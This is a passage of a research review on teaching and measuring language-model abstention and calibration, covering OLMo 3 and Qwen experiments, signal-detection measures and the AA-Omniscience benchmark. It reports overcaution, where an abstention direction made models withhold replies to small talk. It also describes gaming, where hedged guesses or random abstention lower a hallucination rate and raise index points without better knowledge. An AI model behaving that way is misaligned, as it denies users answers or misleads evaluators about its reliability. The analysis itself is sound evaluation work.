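Moon tested what the first version of OLMo 3 had learned by comparing the questions it chose to answer with those chosen by simpler policies that answered equally many. OLMo 3 chose better than a policy that used only surface features, such as the type of fact and how popular the subject was, but no better than a policy based on how often other models got each question right. A copy of OLMo 3 trained on another model's successes and failures chose as well as the copy trained on its own. Moon therefore calls what OLMo 3 learned a "difficulty prior" rather than self-knowledge.

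Such a prior is still useful, because a model will usually get a question wrong if most other models do. But it cannot identify an error that only one model makes on a question that others easily answer correctly.

The timing of the decision may have contributed, because the trained model had to choose between answering and declining before writing an answer. Its score was close to that of an external rule that also decides in advance, by asking the model whether it knows the answer. The trained model trailed further behind the rule based on P(True), which judges a finished answer. A written answer, such as "Saskatoon", may give a model evidence that the question alone does not.

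Qwen2.5-7B did show signs of self-knowledge. The same training at two thresholds raised its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to +0.088. Always abstaining would score 0. Training on its own record also led to better choices than training on another model's. At the 0.9 threshold, 29% of its training questions had an answer as their target, so its training included many more examples of when to answer under a strict rule. This result comes from one run and 500 test questions.

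*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. When both had learned from the same data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The task was different from abstention, but the result shows why a model's success at predicting its own behaviour is weak evidence that it uses information that only it has.

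### Training confidence, and training a separate checker

Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 to state its recalibrated P(True) as a percentage. In two of three runs, the model stated 29% for nearly all its answers (98.9% and 99.7%). In the third, it stated 30% for 63% of them. The Brier score improved by about 0.30 on average, because the original model had claimed near certainty while being right on only about a third of the questions. But the AUROC of the stated percentages was close to chance, 0.29 below that of P(True). The trained models closely resemble successor A, which always states the same confidence.

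Moon treats these runs as a failure of fitting, not as proof that the approach cannot work. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B gave 14 different percentages, and withholding answers rated below 75% gave a score of +0.074. Rewarding Doubt, which used reinforcement learning on checked answers, had already produced informative stated confidence in Llama-3-8B. Moon's training experiments used one fine-tuning recipe and short factual questions, mostly on one 7-billion-parameter model, so other training might still teach a model to follow thresholds. Even the models tested without this training had at most 32 billion parameters.

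Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning. In one version, the penalty for errors matched the threshold stated in the prompt. In a control, the prompts varied in the same way but the penalty stayed fixed. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the control, so matching the penalty to the threshold had no visible added effect on how much coverage changed. Scores varied so much across three training runs that none of the tested changes to the reinforcement learning was reliably better.

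The same researchers had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate checker to judge finished answers. The checker was a copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added weights, and the baseline was the original model's calibrated P(True). The rates below are shares of all TriviaQA questions, calculated from the published coverage and error rates and averaged over the two thresholds.

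| Filter | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) | 15.6% | 4.6% | 0.78 |
| Trained checker | 26.4% | 4.5% | 0.85 |

The checker let through far more right answers without letting through more errors, which caution alone cannot do. On questions from a second dataset, NQ-Open, its AUROC was also higher than that of P(True) (0.79 against 0.65). But only 57% of the answers it let through were right, below both thresholds, so it scored worse than always abstaining. As with RLCR, its ranking of answers carried over to the new questions better than its calibration did. The study did not test whether the checker had learned what Qwen3-14B knows or what is hard for models in general.

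### Adding caution without retraining the model

Prompting takes fewer resources than training, but it can also make a model cautious in the wrong places. Huang and colleagues compared their prompt, which told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer only when completely confident, with four other defences.

| Defence | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to abstain when unsure | 5.6% | 65.2% |
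| Asking the model to reconsider its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Contrasting late layers with earlier ones | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Withholding answers with high entropy | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The prompt removed over a third of the right answers. Three defences kept nearly all of the right answers, and two of them removed more confident errors than the prompt did. Llama-3.1-8B kept only 1.9% of its right answers when asked for a second look.

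The comparison is somewhat biased against the prompt because it counts only wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.95. A model that followed an instruction to abstain unless certain would still make most of those errors and would drop answers it was less sure of. The prompt may have removed many less confident errors that the table leaves out, but it clearly did not solve the problem of confident errors.

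Recalibration can produce an even more misleading improvement. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, asked four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to write Python programs and ran the programs against tests. They then rescaled the models' token-level confidence to match the observed pass rates. To see whether this told them anything about individual programs, they computed the *Brier skill score*:

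$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{\overline{\text{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\text{acc}})}$$

The denominator is the Brier score of a forecaster who gives every program the overall pass rate $\overline{\text{acc}}$ as its probability of passing. A skill of 0 means that the model's confidence does no better than this forecaster, and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Model and test set | Pass rate | Brier score, before → after | Skill after |
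|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 46.0% | 0.459 → 0.248 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 66.1% | 0.300 → 0.224 | 0.001 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0.856 → 0.061 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0.781 → 0.075 | 0.003 |

*Average token probability as confidence, rescaled with a logistic curve.*

CodeLlama's Brier score on BigCodeBench fell by 93%, but almost all of the drop came from lowering its overall confidence to match how rarely its programs work. The highest skill score in any setting, across four confidence measures and two recalibration methods, was 0.041.

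A confidence filter would have failed on the same data, because none of the most confident tenth of the programs that CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for BigCodeBench passed the tests. One likely reason is that token probabilities measure how predictable each piece of code is, and a single predictable but wrong step can break the whole program. Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident. They report that the models still tended to write programs, but they give only one example and no rates.

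### Whether abstention carries over to new questions

If training taught a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge, the skill should carry over to subjects outside the training data. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on questions about facts that change over time, then tested them on common sense, general knowledge and reading comprehension. After supervised fine-tuning on the easier questions, both models correctly abstained more often on the new tests. Fine-tuning on the harder questions helped only the larger model, and reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. The study concludes that abstention is hard to transfer.

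TruthRL is the strongest counterexample when correct answers are counted. Its Llama model rarely abstained on GSM8K's unfamiliar mathematics problems and lost no accuracy there. But the model could solve most of these problems, so the result is only weak evidence about whether it would abstain on the questions it can't answer in a harder unfamiliar subject.

Most other favourable evidence comes from questions with something wrong or missing in them. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trained a model to answer only when the supplied documents contained enough evidence. On unanswerable questions from other datasets, it gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time. A simpler method of training abstention did almost as well, at 10.1%. On answerable questions from the original dataset, the new method's rate of unsupported answers was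 8.3%, compared with 24.8% for a model that always answered. However, it lost some answer quality. Its F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answers, was 0.584, slightly below the simpler method's 0.590, and the model that always answered scored highest.

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) used rewards to train a model to reject claims that did not follow from their evidence, for instance because of a confounding factor. When pressed to act on such claims, the model objected every time and named the specific fault, while three other versions objected in 5% to 25% of cases. It wrongly rejected only 3 of 281 sound claims. This is good evidence that the model was not simply rejecting everything, but only 5 of the sound claims were of a kind not covered in training.

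*Abstain-R1* (2026) also improved refusals of unanswerable questions through reinforcement learning, and the improvement carried over to SelfAware, a separate set of such questions. The SelfAware results cover only the unanswerable questions, so they do not show how often the model refused questions it would have answered correctly. The same doubt applies to part of *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which fine-tuned models on replies adjusted to their knowledge. The version that caught the most questions with false premises or invented concepts also refused most often in general, so it may have caught more of them only because it refused more.

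These studies show that models can learn to spot faulty questions, sometimes in new settings, but a careful reader could find those faults in the text alone. A question about the capital of Saskatchewan has no such fault, so to decline it for the right reason, a model would need information about its own likely answer. Success on unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will withhold its confident errors.

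An experiment on models' internal activity suggests how caution could spread too far. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) used question-answering data to find a direction in a network's activity associated with abstaining. Adding that direction raised abstention to between 88% and 98% on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions, where abstaining made sense. But it also made models withhold answers to small talk more often, raising the rate from at most 14% to between 64% and 90%. When asked "what's up?", for example, a Llama model replied that there was no earlier conversation. Training may not use this direction, but if it does, a model could seem to have learned caution about facts while becoming less likely to respond to prompts of any kind.

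*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) makes that possibility more plausible. It found that training on a single unanswerable mathematics problem changed when Qwen3 models abstained. One problem cannot teach a model which facts it knows, so the training must change either how readily the model uses information it already has or how readily it abstains in general.

### Measuring knowledge and caution separately

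To judge an abstention, researchers need to know what the model would have answered. They can ask every question twice, once with abstention allowed and once without, and grade the second set of answers. This gives two rates: the share of would-be right answers that the model still gives, $H$, and the share of would-be wrong answers that it still gives, $F$. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception, turns them into a measure of discrimination and a measure of caution. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies its formulas to decisions by language models:

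$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero if a model declines right and wrong answers equally often, and grows as the model separates them better. The criterion, $c$, is positive if the model leans towards declining. The formulas assume that the evidence for right answers and the evidence for wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

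| Case | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor B, random abstention | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Successor C, showing only answers at 90% | 92% | 13% | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| Moon's checkpoints with the "I abstain" line | 13% | 2% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Moon's external threshold | 69% | 25% | 1.2 | 0.1 |

*The last two rows are approximate, calculated from averages over 12 checkpoints at a threshold of 0.5.*

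The abstention line and the external threshold led to very different coverage, but the table suggests that most of the difference was in caution. ECE cannot show this because, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out, it does not distinguish between a model whose confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones and a model whose confidence separates them but whose threshold is badly set. Better training could help the first model, while the second may only need a different threshold.

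A model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones well just by sensing which questions are generally difficult. Moon's comparisons with other models' accuracy and with training on another model's record address this possibility, but few other studies include them. For confidence scores, the corresponding minimum comparison is with the Brier score of a constant forecast, which showed that the apparent improvement in code was not real.

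Studies also need three kinds of test questions: ones the model can answer, ones that have an answer the model doesn't know, and ones that nobody could answer. AbstentionBench includes answerable questions, so a model cannot do well on it by always abstaining. But *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark does not separate out problems that have an answer the model can't find. A model gets no credit for sensibly declining such a problem. Without this second kind of question, a study measures how well a model recognises unanswerable questions but may not measure whether it recognises its own ignorance.

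Abstention and confidence need separate scores. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on invented entities, recent events, obscure facts and details missing from a document. Models that abstained more often were not reliably better calibrated on the answers they gave, though 14 models are too few to rule out a link.

Finally, researchers have to vary the prompt and check what they count as an abstention. Adding a few words to the prompt undid most of the abstention that Moon had trained into OLMo 3, and a test with one fixed prompt would have missed this. Under the plain rule at 0.75, Moon's checkpoints declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies, and the grading model classified another 7.7% as containing no answer although they didn't open by declining. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions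 were of this second kind, so a program that searches the first sentence for "I don't know" would have found almost none of them.

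## How released models trade wrong answers against abstentions

Moon could retrain open models and read P(True) from their probabilities. Outsiders usually can't do either with commercial models, but they can count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

### The AA-Omniscience test

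*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a version number, that is meant to be known only to experts. The models can't search for it. The prompt contains an instruction to give just the answer and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but it doesn't specify the penalty for an error.

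A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of each, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention, the same as TruthRL's reward, so a model breaks even by answering when its chance of being correct is 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly.

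The grading rules count some hedged answers as abstentions. In one example given to the grader, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The answer counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. A model that began every guess with "I don't know, but it could be" might get a very low hallucination rate while still showing users all its guesses, though it would also lose credit for the correct ones.

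Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models. Four of them show how differently the measures can rank the same models.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score | Accuracy on answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 42% |

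*Partly calculated from the published figures. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.*

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's because it answered far more questions; the answers the two models gave were about equally reliable. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the chance of being right needed to break even from 50% to 33%.

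### Lowering the rate without knowing more

The model from the first section answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its hallucination rate is 100% because it answers the other 40 incorrectly instead of abstaining. The table compares it with versions that abstain.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score | Accuracy on answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 60% |
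| B: declines a random half | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 10 | 60% |
| Declines a random nine tenths | 6 | 4 | 90 | 4% | 2 | 60% |
| C: answers only at 90% confidence | 55 | 5 | 40 | 11% | 50 | 92% |

Random abstention cuts the rate to 29% and then to 4%, although the remaining answers are no more reliable than before. The rate falls partly because every declined question still counts in the denominator, including those the model would have answered correctly. Successor C has a higher rate than the model that declines nine tenths of questions at random, but it gives about nine times as many right answers.

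A very low rate is therefore not evidence that a model knows much. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, and its name suggests it has only about 1 billion parameters.

Random abstention lowers the net score, but the company's overall ranking doesn't use that score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. By this formula, the original model in the example would earn 6.0 index points, and the version that declines a random half would earn 6.6. The gain is small, but Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that a single point separated Gemini 4 Neon from Gemini 4 Carbon in November.

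### Results from late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test, with 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The table gives version 1.1 results and each model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5's from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the two Gemini rates and the net scores used to calculate the missing figures.

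| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | about 69% | 68% | about 22% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | at least about 66% | at most about 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | about 59% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | at most about 49% | 2–4% |

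The calculation uses the net score, which equals accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. For example, Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%. Two of the accuracies are only bounds. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's, so it should be at least the 66% that Opus 5.5 reached at a slightly lower effort setting. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, and with a rate of 4% its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

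Hallucination rates alone make the models look more different than they are. Astra's rate is more than five times Carbon's, but because Astra gets more questions right, it answers at most a fifth of all questions wrongly, compared with about a twentieth for Carbon.

The best choice of model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon gives about 7 fewer right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Opus 5.5, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon gives at least 10 fewer right answers than Carbon and at most about 3 fewer wrong ones, so it is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

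Carbon's abstentions must be selective. Excluding partially correct answers, about 93% of the answers it gives are right. If it abstained at random, it would be able to answer about 93% of all the questions correctly, but the highest accuracy in the October results was 68%. Carbon may detect its own likely errors, or it may only detect hard questions, as Moon's trained model did.

Argon's low accuracy may mean that it can answer fewer questions correctly than Carbon, or that it abstains on more questions it would have got right. The published figures don't show which, because nobody tested how Argon would have answered the questions it abstained on.

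### Changes from one model to the next

Comparing successive models from one company shows whether right answers fell along with wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro was 56% accurate and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that wrong answers fell by about 17 per 100 questions and right answers by only about one. If the newer model had abstained at random on that scale, it would have lost many more right answers.

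OpenAI's models improved similarly. At maximum effort, the rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company stresses that this improvement did not lower accuracy, whereas improvements in some other models had.

Even so, a new model can lose correct answers by abstaining while its accuracy holds steady or rises, because it may be able to answer more questions correctly than its predecessor. If GPT-6 Astra could have answered 10% more of the questions correctly but its accuracy rose by only 4 points, it would have withheld correct answers to 6% of the questions.

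The latest figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 59%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but the difference doesn't show that the newer model guesses more, because the earlier figure predates version 1.1. That version added new questions and rewrote others, which could change the rate. It also removed questions that nearly every model gets right, but this should hardly affect a rate based only on the questions a model misses.

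### Whether a stated penalty changes the decision

AA-Omniscience tells models only that abstaining is better than being wrong, whereas a stated penalty specifies how many points a wrong answer loses. Before training their own models, Mohamadi and colleagues tested stated penalties on 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, using questions from GSM8K, MedQA and GPQA. The prompts allowed abstention, set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked the models to maximise their expected score.

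The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. On GSM8K, neither rate changed much as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right would average 0.8 points per question at the lowest penalty and −9.1 at the highest, while one that always abstains would score 0. Models trained for reasoning did no better than the others, and in some cases accuracy fell when the penalty was high.

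Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that training has ingrained a habit of answering that prompts cannot override. Overconfidence could produce the same behavior. A model that wrongly estimates that each answer has a 99.5% chance of being right should answer even at a penalty of 100. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to tell the model its chance of being right, as Moon did with open models.

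Models also seem to abstain more often on questions about obscure facts than on problems they can work through or multiple-choice questions. In the AA-Omniscience results from the same year, one model declined to answer 58% of the questions.

In a case study in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* article, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold stated in the prompt rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, they scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. Under this scoring rule, that happens exactly when the share of correct answers among those given is below the threshold. So more than a quarter of the answers given at 0.75 were wrong, as were more than a tenth of those given at 0.9.

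### Which prompts move abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the model's choice between answering and abstaining by changing only the prompt. Their prompt combines a request for stated confidence, a scoring rule, and five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and an abstention earned 0.4. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%.

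Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked it for its best guess anyway. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Method | Coverage | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 45% | 52% | −5 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 23% | 6% | 45 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 38% | 18% | 37 |
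| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 20% | 34 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40 |

*Right and wrong answers are shares of all questions. They and the points follow from the published coverage and error rates.*

I-CALM removed more than half of the wrong answers and kept about four fifths of the right ones. But under the payoffs stated in its prompt, the model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because only 64% of its answers were right. Simply permitting the model to say "I don't know" scored highest, although Zong and colleagues think this causes too much abstention. Their objection is reasonable for a user who places more value on right answers than these payoffs reflect.

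The two prompts differed mainly in how cautious they made the model. Sensitivity, the signal-detection measure from the previous section, was about 1.1 with simple permission and 1.2 with I-CALM. The criterion, which measures caution, was 0.6 with permission and −0.3 with I-CALM.

The same permission had very different effects on other models. Coverage was 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On both, I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones better than a threshold on stated confidence did at about the same coverage. On GPT-5 mini, the threshold was slightly better.

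Zong and colleagues also varied the parts of the prompt. The announced payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect on whether models abstained. Asking for confidence kept models from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles concentrated abstentions somewhat more on questions the models were likely to get wrong. A developer can therefore change how often a commercial model abstains without retraining it, but needs to test the prompt on each model.

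### What developers report

Developers publish their own error rates, which can differ greatly from outside measurements. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance, and it has since changed the rate again.

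Artificial Analysis measured 51% and 92% for the same two models. The two sets of figures evidently measure different things, so both may be correct. AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen to be hard and counts only those the model fails to answer correctly, so its rates are bound to be much higher than the share of errors among all replies to ordinary questions. Both sets show a large improvement from Sol to Astra.

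None of these rates measures calibration, because AA-Omniscience doesn't collect confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result and leaderboard include a calibration score, and that reviewers treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. Adding a calibration score would take little extra work for some tests. Artificial Analysis already asks models for a confidence score with every answer on HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 difficult questions, but its methodology doesn't mention reporting anything beyond the test scores.

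### Why these comparisons cannot identify a method

Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (59%) differ in their training data, in every stage of post-training, and probably in size, so the gap between their rates doesn't support the conclusion that Google penalises wrong answers in training and OpenAI doesn't. A penalty for errors could produce a low rate, but so could example conversations in which the assistant often declines, or a reward model that scores cautious answers higher.

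Developers' general descriptions of their training don't settle the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the index partly to fewer hallucinations, which describes its behaviour, not its training.

A released product may combine more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists several Claude models with a "fallback", and an older entry for Claude Fable 5 names Opus 4.8 as the fallback, so a second model seems to answer some requests. Effort settings also affect scores. In one set of results, GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher net score at high effort than at the next higher setting.

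To isolate a method's effect, a developer would have to train the same starting model with and without it and publish both results. Tülu 3's checkpoints make such comparisons possible for an open model. For commercial models, outsiders can at least use Zong and colleagues' procedure and ask for a best guess after every abstention. That would show how many of Argon's abstentions replaced a correct answer, but not which part of its training caused them.
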